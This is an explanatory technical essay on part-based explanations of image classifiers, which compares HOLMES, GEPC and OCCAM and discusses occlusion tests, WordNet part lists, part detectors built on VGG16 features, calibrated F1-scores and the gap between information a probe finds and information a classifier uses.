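# Explaining image classifiers by named object parts, and testing reliance on parts by occlusion

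## Explaining a classifier's decision by naming parts of the object

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "minibus". Part-based explanation methods aim to identify what in the picture the label depended on. They examine an already trained classifier without changing it. Typically, they list the parts that an object of the predicted class has, find each part in the picture, and cover the parts one at a time to measure how much the classifier's confidence drops.

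Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a horse in front of a fence as "horse". An older kind of explanation produces a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that is brightest where the pixels mattered most to the label. If the bright patch covers the horse's head, its neck and two fence rails behind the neck, the label may have depended on any of these or on some mixture, and the heatmap could look much the same in each case.

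The worry about the fence is realistic. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both did very well on the horse pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection. One was a deep neural network and the other an older design, the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed. Heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision considerably and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". When the researchers grouped the older classifier's horse heatmaps by similarity, one group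 centred on wooden hurdles and other riding surroundings.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a similar failure in a model that scores how much an image differs from a reference collection. When the reference collection was general photographs and horses were the anomalies, the model gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

The heatmap exposed the classifier's reliance on the source tag because the tag was well away from the horse. Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, the central early work on part-based explanation, acknowledge that a heatmap that lands on the background can be enough to expose a wrong correlation. They criticize heatmaps that land in the right place as "shallow explanations", which mark a region but don't name what is in it. A person justifying the label "cat" will mention the ears and the tail, and the authors want the network's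 decisions explained in the same way.

Lapuschkin and colleagues labeled a bright corner of the heatmap "tag" by hand, then cut the tag out of the image to check whether the classifier relied on it. Part-based methods automate both steps for a whole list of names.

### Inside the classifier

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which can be viewed as two parts in sequence. The *feature extractor* is a long stack of layers that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features. Its early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and its late layers respond to complicated shapes. The *classification head* is a short stack of layers that turns the features into one score per class. For a picture $x$, the classifier computes $f_C(f_F(x))$, where $f_F$ is the feature extractor and $f_C$ is the classification head.

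The raw score for a class is its *logit*. Logits can be any size, so a final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The classifier's "confidence" usually means $P_c$.

A class's logit and its softmax confidence can change differently, which matters for any method that reports a loss of confidence. For example, a three-class classifier with logits of 6 for horse, 4 for cow and 2 for dog has a confidence of 0.87 in "horse". If covering part of the image raises the cow logit to 6 and leaves the other two unchanged, confidence in "horse" falls to 0.50, a loss of 43% of its original value. Conversely, if the horse logit drops from 12 to 9 while cow and dog stay at 4 and 2, confidence in "horse" falls by less than 1%. *Deep Inside Convolutional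 Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated artificial pictures that maximised a class's logit rather than its softmax confidence, because an optimiser can raise the confidence simply by lowering the logits of the other classes.

The same authors introduced an early method for making the kind of heatmap in the opening example, which they called a *saliency map*. It takes the derivative of the class's logit with respect to each pixel, which needs only one backward pass through the network. Each pixel's value in the map is the absolute value of its derivative (for colour pictures, the largest among the colour channels). A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. Later methods calculate the values differently; for instance, Lapuschkin and colleagues divide the score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole score.

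A derivative describes how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the picture. Covering an entire head is a large change, and the network is far from linear, so the derivative may not predict the effect. Covering the head and running the classifier again measures the effect directly.

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computation. *Transfer learning* avoids most of this by keeping the feature extractor of a network trained for one task and training only a new classification head for another task. Dibitonto and colleagues use it to build *part detectors*. They keep the feature extractor of the *original classifier* (the one whose decision they want to explain) and train a new classification head on top of it to tell, say, horse heads from horse legs. Because the feature extractor does not change, the part detector can use only the features that the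 original classifier already computes.

### Wholes, parts and kinds

The part names can come from an *ontology*, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them, such as "a wheel is part of a car". The best-known resource of this kind is WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words, which many researchers use as an ontology although its creators don't claim it is one. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that together stand for one meaning (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). Labelled links connect the synsets, and two types of link matter for explaining classifiers.

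Kind-of links run from a specific term to a more general one. A sugar maple is a kind of maple, and a maple is a kind of tree. The relation is transitive, so a sugar maple is also a kind of tree. The narrower term is called the *hyponym* and the broader one the *hypernym*.

Whole-part links connect a hat to its brim. The hat is the *holonym* and the brim is the *meronym*, and HOLMES takes its name from these two words. WordNet distinguishes component parts from substances, such as gin in a martini, and members, such as a ship in a fleet (both are Miller's examples). Component parts are the useful ones here because a grey patch can cover a part like the brim separately, which isn't possible with a substance like the gin.

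If a part list has no entry for "seagull", a program can follow kind-of links up the hierarchy to "bird" and use the bird's parts. Most of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that takes its labels from WordNet, so every ImageNet class already has a place in the hierarchy. The rest of the discussion uses "class" for holonym and "part" for meronym.

### The procedure in four steps

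With those pieces in hand, a part-based explanation of the horse photograph goes as follows.

1. **List the parts.** The classifier has predicted "horse", so the method collects names of things a horse has: head, torso, leg, tail.
2. **Detect and locate them.** For each name, the method decides whether the part is visible and where. The result may be a *part heatmap*, which gives every pixel a score for how strongly it signals the part. A cut-off then turns the heatmap into a *part mask*, a yes-or-no region that the method treats as the part.
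3. **Cover each part.** The method replaces the pixels inside one mask with a *fill*, such as plain grey, and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.
4. **Measure the loss.** The original classifier scores the altered photograph. If the score for "horse" was $s$ before and is $s'$ now, the *confidence drop* is $100 \times (s - s')/s$ per cent.

The output is a set of pairs, each containing a named region and how much the score fell without that region.

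Three methods recur at every step from here on. HOLMES, from a 2023 conference paper, follows the recipe above most literally. It uses part detectors on the classifier's own features and locates the parts with Grad-CAM, a common saliency method. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) introduced GEPC, which copies part labels from a few annotated pictures onto many unlabelled ones and looks for small sets of regions that are enough on their own for the classifier to give its label. It then combines the results into rules made of part names, such as "head, wing and beak", that cover many pictures of a class. OCCAM (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) works on classifiers that outsiders can only query, by sending in pictures and reading the scores that come back. It builds an ontology from the measured losses instead of starting with one.

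| Step | HOLMES | GEPC | OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | Existing part lists for the class | Part labels that people draw on a small set of pictures | A multimodal language model proposes concepts for each picture, whether or not they are parts |
| Detect and locate | Part detectors, then one heatmap per part | Matching of each region to a similar annotated picture | A segmentation model that takes a text description |
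| Cover | One part at a time, in grey | Everything except a small set of regions, by blurring | One concept at a time, with an inpainted background |
| Measure | Percentage loss in the class's score | Whether the score stays above 90% of the original | Loss in the class's score |

As the first row implies, HOLMES would never test the fence in the photograph, because a fence is not part of a horse. Dibitonto and colleagues use two lists of horse parts. One has head, torso, leg and tail, and the other, for the ImageNet class "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), has tail, legs, fur, hooves, feet and head. Neither includes the neck. HOLMES would report on the head but could give at most a hint about the fence. If covering each listed part in turn lowers the class score only slightly, the decision may depend on something off the list, or the parts left uncovered may be enough to support it. OCCAM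 can include "fence" if the language model generates it.

The third row does not show that the methods use different logic. HOLMES and OCCAM remove a part and leave everything else, while GEPC keeps a few regions and blurs everything else. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formalizes this difference. Keeping a set of pixels and masking the others tests whether the set is *sufficient*, and masking the set while keeping the others tests whether it is *necessary*.

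Removing one part at a time can give a different answer from keeping one part at a time. If a classifier returns "horse" with full confidence whenever the head or the torso is visible, covering either one alone doesn't change its confidence. Removing one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither part matters, while keeping one part at a time would show that each is enough. This can happen with real pictures too. Rathore and Tadepalli base their search on the observation that a single picture often has several minimal sets of regions, each sufficient by itself. A small confidence drop when the head is covered therefore shows that the classifier could do without the head in this picture, but not that it made no use of the head.

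### Presence, location and dependence

A part explanation usually shows a name, a coloured region and a percentage in one figure, and it's easy to treat one as evidence for another. They address three separate questions: whether the network contains information about the part, where the part is in the picture, and whether the decision depends on it.

If a part detector with a new classification head can tell horse heads from horse legs in held-out pictures, then the features carry that information, but the original classification head may not use it for the label "horse". Dibitonto and colleagues assume that the features of characteristic parts are useful for recognising the whole object, and call the assumption reasonable. It probably is for many parts. But an ImageNet classifier has to separate a thousand classes, and a feature that responds to tails may be in the network because it helps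 recognise some other animal.

Researchers check the location of a part heatmap by comparing it with boxes or outlines that people drew by hand. This comparison doesn't use the classifier's decision, so it can't show whether the classifier needed the part. The source tag in the PASCAL pictures, for example, was in the same corner for both classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, but only one needed it.

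Testing whether a classifier depends on a part requires changing the picture and measuring how the score changes. Even models built to explain their own decisions need this test. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested several such models on a standard set of bird photographs by blurring the body part that belongs to each concept. In one configuration, trained with labels for whole classes rather than single pictures, blurring the matching part lowered the concept's score by 0.755 when that part was the head but by only 0.135 when it was another part, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score for a concept that named the wing often depended on the head. Another model had a different fault, in that removing a part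 changed its predictions but hardly changed its concept scores.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a classifier whose logit is exactly the sum of one term per part. The paper points out that any classifier with a linear last layer would pass the test of whether its terms add up to the logit, so passing it does not establish what each part contributed. The paper therefore also removes the parts from the picture and checks whether the terms predict the effect.

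Where a part is and how much the classifier relies on it are separate questions, but measuring reliance depends on locating the part correctly. The drop in confidence comes from hiding whatever the mask covers. Dibitonto and colleagues found that a mask for the legs sometimes includes grass or soil, so the percentage given for "legs" also reflects the ground. They also warn that a patch of constant colour has a shape, which can bias the classifier towards objects that look like it.

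## Choosing the list of parts

The results of a part-based method can't cover a part missing from its list. If the list includes a part the object doesn't have, the method still searches every picture for that part, and it may highlight some region and give a confidence drop for it.

### From a class name to a list

HOLMES looks up the predicted class in a knowledge base, which can be any resource that records a thing's parts and whether they are visible. If the class has no entry, as with the seagull, HOLMES moves up WordNet to the first broader class that has one and uses that class's parts. It then keeps only the visible parts and discards any that lie wholly inside another. In Dibitonto and colleagues' example of a cat, the head, legs, feet and tail stay on the list, but the mouth and whiskers are discarded because they are within the head.

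That last step is needed because part-whole relations chain together. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (Proietti and Lenci, 2025) gives the example of a bird. A feather is part of a wing and a wing is part of a bird, so a feather is also part of a bird. A knowledge base can therefore list both "feather" and "wing" as parts of a bird, although covering the wing also covers its feathers. Linguists disagree about how far such chains extend. On one account, they stop where one thing is merely attached to another, so fingers are part of the hand but not of the arm. This dispute doesn't affect HOLMES, because its rule depends only on whether one region contains the other.

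The price is detail. If a classifier recognises cats by their whiskers, HOLMES can at best report that it relies on the head.

### The lists HOLMES used

Dibitonto and colleagues tested HOLMES with two sets of part lists. The first comes from PASCAL-Part, which adds boxes around objects and their parts to the pictures of PASCAL VOC 2010. VOC has twenty classes. Two of them (person and potted plant) have no counterpart among the original classifier's thousand ImageNet classes, and another five, such as boat and sofa, have no part boxes. That leaves 13 classes with about four parts each.

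The second set has 559 parts across 81 ImageNet classes, or about seven per class. The names come from Visual Attributes for Concepts (VISA), a dataset that *The red one!* (2016) describes as covering 500 concrete concepts and 636 attributes. VISA supplies only names, whereas PASCAL-Part also has pictures with the parts marked, so HOLMES has to search the web for example pictures of VISA's parts. A search for "butterfly head" tends to return whole butterflies, which don't help teach a detector what the head looks like. Dibitonto and colleagues therefore left out small things and kept to medium-sized and large animals and man-made objects.

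| Class | Source | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, dog, cat, bird | PASCAL-Part | head, torso, leg, tail |
| Cow | PASCAL-Part | head, torso, leg, horn |
| Bottle | PASCAL-Part | body, cap |
| Sorrel, zebra, ibex | VISA | tail, legs, fur, hooves, feet, head |
| Hog | VISA | tail, legs, feet, hooves, fur, curly tail, udder, head |
| Rock python | VISA | scales, head |
| Hammer, hatchet | VISA | handle, head |
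| Freight car, minivan, sports car and five others | VISA | wheels, steering wheels, windows, mirror, bonnet, light, roof, number plate, bumper, door, trunk, belts |

People made many of the decisions about the part lists, although the paper's abstract presents the construction of part detectors as automatic. The researchers chose the 81 classes. For the six animals in PASCAL-Part, they followed a selection from earlier work on interpretable networks, and for the other seven classes they decided which parts to keep by majority vote. For VISA, they had to sort the parts by hand into those that contain others and those that lie inside them before a program could remove the contained ones. The rule about parts inside parts therefore relied on human judgement, and the results are uneven.

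### Where the lists go wrong

The sorrel list includes both hooves and feet, although a horse's hoof is hard to separate from its foot. Fur is a stranger entry because it covers almost the entire animal. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the fur and remove nearly everything else. Proietti and Lenci describe a distinction from linguistics between segmental parts, which occupy their own space, like the rooms of a house, and systemic parts, which run through the whole, like its electric cables. Covering one part at a time makes sense for segmental parts, but fur is closer to a systemic part, and covering all of it would cover almost the whole horse.

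When parts overlap, the explanation can count the same evidence twice. Dibitonto and colleagues show a sorrel whose masks for legs and hooves came out very similar. Similar masks tend to produce similar confidence drops, which a reader could mistake for two independent findings. The researchers conclude that the method works better with a few well-separated parts. By that standard, the four-part horse list is better than the six-part sorrel list, though less detailed. Longer lists also go with less accurate part detectors.

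Some entries are wrong. The box turtle, which lives mostly on land, is listed with flippers. The hog is listed with both a tail and a curly tail. The freight car is listed with a bonnet, a steering wheel and seat belts, possibly because "car" belongs to two synsets in WordNet, one for automobiles and one for railway cars, and the lookup ended at the wrong one. The passenger car, which in ImageNet is a railway carriage, has the same list of parts.

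Omissions are harder to spot. The rock python's list has no tail, though the lists for the two rattlesnakes among the 81 classes do. The lists for the ibex and the ram leave out horns, which many people would mention first. Perhaps someone counted horns as part of the head. If so, the convention differs from that of PASCAL-Part, which lists both for the cow. Gaps like these are common in attribute lists that people write. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) discusses the McRae norms, attributes that volunteers named for 541 concepts, and notes that such norms may list teeth for a tiger but not for a cat. Volunteers mention what strikes them, and they favour attributes that are easy to name. So a part's absence from such a list is weak evidence that the object lacks it.

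Even a correct list may not distinguish one class from another. Seven wild cats, including the lion, leopard and cheetah, share the same list (head, tail, legs, fur and feet), and the zebra has the same parts as the sorrel, a horse. A classifier probably relies most on stripes to tell a zebra from a horse, but stripes are a pattern, not a part. They appear on the head, legs and torso, so covering any one of these leaves many stripes visible. Borrowing parts from a broader class makes this worse, because a list for "bird" can only contain parts that all birds share.

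### Parts the picture doesn't show

VISA records attributes for a concept in general. *The red one!* points out that a general attribute may not hold for the instance in a particular picture. A horse in tall grass has legs, but the picture doesn't show them.

HOLMES scores every part on the list for every picture, including parts it doesn't detect, and its output doesn't always make clear which those are. In one example from Dibitonto and colleagues, the part detector failed to recognise the head in a picture of a jaguar. It highlighted no region, so HOLMES covered nothing and recorded a confidence drop of zero. A detected head that the classifier could do without would also get a zero, so readers need to check the heatmap as well as the number.

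Missing parts can do more damage when a system uses the list to decide on the class. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which each of 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts. The parts list is correct because the generator builds the birds from it, but FunnyBirds also removes one or more parts from many of its pictures. In one experiment, 34% of the test pictures had parts removed, and on these even a perfect reader of the visible parts could identify a single class only 30% of the time, compared with 97% for complete birds.

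A trained network may hide the absence of a part by guessing that it is there. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a bird whose tail is missing. A concept bottleneck model reported a tail anyway and predicted the wrong class. It had been trained in the usual way, with the class's full set of parts as the label for every picture, so it had learned to name parts whether or not they were visible.

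### How many entries are wrong?

Most papers don't check their tables entry by entry, but Ngo and colleagues did so for road signs. Their pictures came from a worldwide collection by the mapping company Mapillary. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) reports that there was no known globally valid taxonomy of traffic signs. Ngo and colleagues therefore had no official table to copy, and wrote rules to derive one from the names of the sign labels. The table gave the shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text for each of 400 labels, making 2,000 entries.

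They then compared the entries for each label with up to eight photographs of the sign. They changed 728 entries, or 36%, and two thirds of the labels needed at least one change. Shapes accounted for 214 of the corrections, background colours for 183 and border colours for 178. The draft followed the shapes and colours of the Vienna Convention, an international agreement on road signs, but many of the photographs came from countries whose signs differ. Warning signs in the Americas and Australia, for instance, are often yellow diamonds. Only 30 pictograms needed changing, and 10 of those changes merged variants of one design. Twelve labels had no photographs, so they left those entries unchanged.

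Most of these entries are attributes, not parts, and a rule that assumes the same convention worldwide can easily be wrong. I don't expect every parts list to have a third of its entries mistaken.

But the mistakes arose the same way as the freight car's bonnet. A general rule produced a plausible entry, and nobody had yet looked at a picture.

Ngo and colleagues also measured how wrong table entries affect the error rate of their system, OCVE, which reads each bird part separately and names a class only if the readings fit that class's entries and no other's. With the correct table, 0.5% of its answers on classes it had not seen in training were wrong. When they replaced 5% of the entries with wrong ones, the error rate rose to 4.4%. With 10%, 20% and 30% wrong entries, it rose to 11.2%, 24% and 38%. Wrong entries affect HOLMES less, because it uses the list only to choose which parts to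 cover, so they can't change the predicted class. However, a wrong entry can still lead HOLMES to report a meaningless percentage for a part that doesn't exist.

### Other ways to get the names

Dibitonto and colleagues argue that web search frees HOLMES from the closed world of labelled datasets, and it does let HOLMES find pictures of parts that nobody has annotated. But the list for each class is still closed and contains only parts of the object, so correcting the list for a horse will never add something outside the horse, such as a fence. The alternatives differ in how far they open up the list.

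One option is to ask experts. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) uses a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and relations, to record what specialists know about the architectural styles of monuments. The methodology was applied to MonuMAI, a collection of photographs of building facades with the architectural elements marked. An expert can state which elements should determine the style. For example, a pointed arch suggests Gothic. HOLMES's lists don't indicate which parts should determine the class, and four of the PASCAL-Part animals share the same list.

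Researchers can also use the graph to measure whether a classifier's reasons agree with the experts'. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues calculated how much each detected element contributed to the predicted style and drew these contributions as a graph. They then measured its edit distance from the expert graph, which is the amount of change needed to turn one graph into the other. Their methods reduced this distance from 0.93 to 0.55 in the best case, and they report a 3.6% improvement in performance over an earlier classifier for the same collection.

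X-NeSyL trains a new classifier that works from detected parts, and penalises it in training when its reasons depart from the expert graph. HOLMES instead examines a classifier that already exists. The expert graph could serve as a parts list for HOLMES, and in a specialised field it would probably be better than VISA. It would still leave out anything the experts didn't think of, which is often what auditors are looking for.

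In GEPC, users choose the part names. Rathore and Tadepalli took a random 15% of the pictures in each class of two standard collections, one of 200 bird species and one of 196 types of car, and had people mark the parts. This came to about nine pictures per bird species. The labels for one bird were head, wings, tail, beak, eye, foot, chest and background. Beak and eye are inside the head, an overlap that HOLMES's rule would forbid. GEPC avoids the overlap by giving each small region of a picture exactly one label, so "head" in effect means the rest of the head.

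For ImageNet pictures, Rathore and Tadepalli used PartImageNet, which has part labels for every pixel in about 24,000 pictures from 158 ImageNet classes. That is nearly twice as many classes as Dibitonto and colleagues covered with VISA, and the pictures are already marked. Users who choose their own part names can suit them to their question, but they then have to spend some hours marking the parts on pictures.

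The "background" label matters most for the fence. With it, GEPC can show that a classifier needs some of the background to reach its usual confidence, although a single label can't distinguish a fence from grass. Rathore and Tadepalli gave up part of this advantage when they wrote rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body". They removed the relations that involved background because they found them uninformative, and the remaining rules covered fewer pictures. Someone worried about fences should look first at the pictures that were no longer covered.

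Language models can also write the list. Proietti and Lenci tested several on the part-whole relation and found that models trained to follow instructions were far better at producing parts for a given object than at judging whether one thing is part of another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. If the pattern holds, it is reasonable to use a language model to draft the list, but not to check it.

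Whoever writes the list, each entry has to be something an occlusion test can cover. For the PASCAL-Part horse, *CLIP-QDA* (2023) lists the concepts equine, hooved, maned, tailed and galloping. This list includes the mane, which HOLMES's list lacks, but "equine" restates the class and "galloping" has no region of its own. A model that scores pictures against words, like the one *CLIP-QDA* describes, can use such a list, but an occlusion test could use only part of it.

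OCCAM has no list of parts for the class at all. Russo and colleagues get the concepts for each picture from Gemma 3, a multimodal language model with 27 billion parameters, and drop any that the segmentation model can't find. On Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, this left at least one usable concept for 99.6% of the pictures, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, a 2025 method with a fixed vocabulary. OCCAM therefore nearly always has something to test, but the comparison doesn't show whether it tests the right concepts.

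The benefit is clearest in a volleyball example. Russo and colleagues applied OCCAM to several classifiers that match pictures with text, and found that hair was among the influential concepts for all of them and smiling faces were influential for two. A list of the parts of a volleyball would have missed both, because they belong to the players. For one classifier OCCAM also named "youth", which is harder to interpret. Youth has no outline, so the mask presumably covered a young person, and removing the person can't show whether their age affected the classification.

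An open list also allows entries that a parts list would exclude. For a picture of a macaw, the language model generated the list eye, beak, feathers and macaw. Removing the "macaw" removes the whole bird, so any decent classifier will lose confidence in "macaw". In the summary for that class, removing parrot, avian, tropical bird, macaw and plumage caused the largest average drops, while removing the beak or eye caused very small ones. According to the generated explanation, the classifier relies on "high-level category cues" more than on the beak or the eye. A simpler reading is that most of the names with large drops refer to the whole bird. Russo and colleagues record the size of each mask, and they adjusted the scores for it in their experiments with text-matching classifiers, which should help.

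An open list may also omit the feature the classifier relies on. The language model selects which things in a picture to name, without any information about what the classifier uses. People overlooked the source tag in the PASCAL horse pictures, and a language model might too. OCCAM would test the tag only if the language model named it and the segmentation model could find it.

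## Training part detectors on the classifier's own features

Once it has a list of parts for the class, HOLMES needs a program that can recognise each part in a picture. Dibitonto and colleagues build this part detector out of the original classifier, which in all their experiments is VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. For a picture $x$ and a class $c$ with the parts list $P_c$, the two models are

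$$\mathcal{H}(x) = f_C(f_F(x)), \qquad \mathcal{M}^c(x) = f_{P_c}(f_F(x))$$

The original classifier $\mathcal{H}$ and the part detector $\mathcal{M}^c$ share the frozen feature extractor $f_F$. Training updates only the new classification head, $f_{P_c}$.

Each class has its own detector, which ends in a softmax over that class's parts. The horse detector classifies a picture as head, torso, leg or tail, and the bottle detector classifies it as body or cap. Training adjusts the classification head until the correct part gets a high score on pictures that each show a single part.

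### The training pictures

For the 13 PASCAL-Part classes, those pictures are crops that the researchers cut out along each part's hand-drawn box. VGG16 takes square pictures, so they widened the box to a square as far as the neighbouring boxes allowed and padded the rest. Some parts are more common than others (a horse has more legs than heads), so they added altered copies to even out the numbers. They rotated and sheared these copies, then blurred them, embossed them or added noise. This gave about 750 crops per part, or 1,400 with the copies.

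The researchers used 81% of these for training, 9% for validation and 10% for testing. The paper describes this split after the copying. If they worked in that order, altered copies of the same crop may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the test scores.

For the 81 ImageNet classes, HOLMES searches the web for the class and part together, as in "sorrel head". It takes up to 40 pictures from Google and 60 from Bing, which the researchers found slightly more reliable. For each picture, it then adds as many as five that Google lists as visually similar. The limits are low because the results get worse further down. Later results for "sorrel head", for example, include plants and flowers, because sorrel is also a herb.

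The searches produced about 450 pictures per part. HOLMES discarded 18% as duplicates and 11% as outliers, which left about 320. The researchers set the outlier filter in advance to expect 15% outliers among the pictures left after removing duplicates, or about 12% of the original number, so the 11% is not an estimate of how many search results were wrong. The filter also compares pictures by VGG16's own features, so it may discard a correct picture that VGG16 represents in an unusual way. That would make the remaining set somewhat easier for a detector built on VGG16.

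The search term serves as the label, so a picture returned for "sorrel hooves" counts as hooves even if it mostly shows legs. Dibitonto and colleagues found the pictures generally relevant, but less so for parts that people rarely search for. They also had trouble finding pictures that show only one part.

### Scoring the detectors

Recall and precision measure how well a detector recognises a part such as the tail. Recall is the share of tail pictures that it labels "tail", and precision is the share of its "tail" labels that are correct. The F1-score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

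Precision depends on how common tails are in the test set. If tails make up a quarter of the pictures, there are three pictures without tails for every picture of one, and the detector could mistake any of them for a tail. If tails make up a twelfth, there are eleven. A class with a long parts list would therefore get lower F1-scores than a class with a short one, even if their detectors made each kind of mistake at the same rate.

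HOLMES uses a corrected version from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. Let $\pi$ be the actual share of tails in the test set and $\pi_0$ a fixed reference share. With $TP$ for the number of correct "tail" answers and $FP$ for the number of wrong ones, the calibrated precision is

$$\mathrm{Prec}_c = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}$$

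The fraction in front of $FP$ scales the wrong answers to the number one would expect if tails had the reference share. The calibrated F1-score is the harmonic mean of this precision and the ordinary recall. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, writes the same score in terms of rates:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR} + \dfrac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}}$$

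TPR is the recall, FNR is the share of tails that the detector misses, and FPR is the share of other pictures that it wrongly labels "tail". This form no longer contains $\pi$.

A detector that finds 80% of tails and mislabels 5% of everything else as tails has an ordinary F1-score of 0.82 when tails are a quarter of the pictures and 0.68 when they are a twelfth. With $\pi_0 = 0.5$, its calibrated score is 0.86 in both cases, but with $\pi_0 = 0.1$ it is 0.71. Calibrated scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same reference share $\pi_0$.

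The detectors averaged 0.90 on PASCAL-Part (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.70 on the ImageNet classes (standard deviation 0.16). Dibitonto and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to PASCAL-Part's hand-drawn boxes, which are more precise than search results. HOLMES includes a part in its explanation only if the part's detector scores above 0.7, so the average ImageNet part is at the cut-off.

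The scores also fall as the parts list gets longer. The researchers suggest that with more parts, the web pictures for different parts overlap more. They add that the kind of object may also matter, and that the two effects are hard to separate because tools have one to four parts, animals three to eight and vehicles more than eight. Choosing among more parts is also harder, and calibration doesn't remove that difficulty, although it corrects for how common each part is. With $\pi_0 = 0.5$, guessing at random among $n$ parts earns a calibrated score of $2/(n+2)$, which is 0.33 for four parts and 0.14 for twelve.

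All these scores come from pictures of single parts. When HOLMES explains a classification, the detector gets a picture of the whole object, so the F1-score doesn't directly measure how well it detects parts in such pictures.

### No option for "none of these"

The softmax scores for the parts always add up to one, and the list of parts has no entry for "absent", so the detector has to favour some part even if the picture shows none of them.

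Suppose the horse detector receives a picture of a fence with no horse. The raw scores might be 1.0 for head, 0.2 for torso, 2.0 for leg (fence posts are upright and thin) and 0.1 for tail. The softmax turns these into a score of 0.59 for "leg". If the picture instead shows a horse with all four parts in plain view, and each part gets a raw score of 8, the softmax gives each part 0.25, so "leg" scores less than half as high for the horse as for the fence.

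The detector can still give a single part a low score, as it did for the head in the jaguar picture, but it can't reject all the parts at once. Its training doesn't teach it to do so either, because every training picture shows some part of the class. The usual remedy is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each part, using plenty of pictures that don't contain the part. Several of the methods below work this way.

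### Present in the features, but not necessarily used

A good detector shows that the original classifier's features contain enough information to tell the parts apart. Dibitonto and colleagues conclude that knowledge about object parts is "implicitly embedded" in the network. Their results support this if it means that the information is available, but don't show that the original classification head uses that information to recognise a horse.

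A made-up network with only two features illustrates the gap. The torso feature is 1 when a horse's torso is visible and 0 otherwise, and the tail feature is defined the same way for the tail. The logit for "horse" is three times the torso feature, with zero weight on the tail feature. The only other class, "cow", has a constant logit of 1. A part detector on the same two features gives "torso" a raw score of four times the torso feature and "tail" a raw score of four times the tail feature.

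| Visible | Torso feature | Tail feature | Part detector | Confidence in "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso and tail | 1 | 1 | torso 50%, tail 50% | 88% |
| Torso only | 1 | 0 | torso 98% | 88% |
| Tail only | 0 | 1 | tail 98% | 27% |

This detector makes no mistakes on pictures of single parts, so its F1-score is 1.0 for both parts. Yet the tail does not affect the classification.

Researchers who study language models call a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal values a *probe*, so a part detector is a probe for parts. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the distinction between information being available and being causally used is well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, adds that internal values can include leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

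A common precaution is to keep the probe simple. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex one may compute things the network does not. By that standard, the HOLMES detectors are fairly complex. Their classification head has the same structure as VGG16's, with three layers and around 120 million weights, so it can combine features in ways the original head never does. Simplicity isn't sufficient, though, because the detector in the two-feature example is linear and still finds a tail that the classifier doesn't use for the class.

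### How often do the two go together?

HOLMES assumes that the features of characteristic parts help to recognise the whole object. The best direct evidence for this predates HOLMES. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested whether the filters of AlexNet, a 2012 network, respond to the parts in PASCAL-Part. A filter is a small pattern detector that a convolutional network slides over the picture. They treated each filter's strongest responses as guesses at where a part was. They gave the filters considerable help by training a correction to fit the guessed boxes to the part and using an algorithm to search for the best combination of filters for each part.

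Even so, only 34 of 105 parts had a filter or combination of filters that detected them acceptably. These were mostly large or distinctive parts, such as torsos, heads and wheels. The HOLMES detectors do much better on the same collection, but they have an easier task. They choose between a handful of parts in a crop, using all the features at once, whereas the filters had to find the parts in whole pictures.

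Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to judge what each filter responded to. About 7% of filters responded to a part, and most showed no consistent pattern. Of the filters that mattered most for recognising each class (about nine per class), 40% responded to parts. Parts that help to tell classes apart were also more likely to have a filter. So the assumption behind HOLMES holds as a tendency. But 60% of the filters that mattered most responded to something other than a part, which a list of parts would not name.

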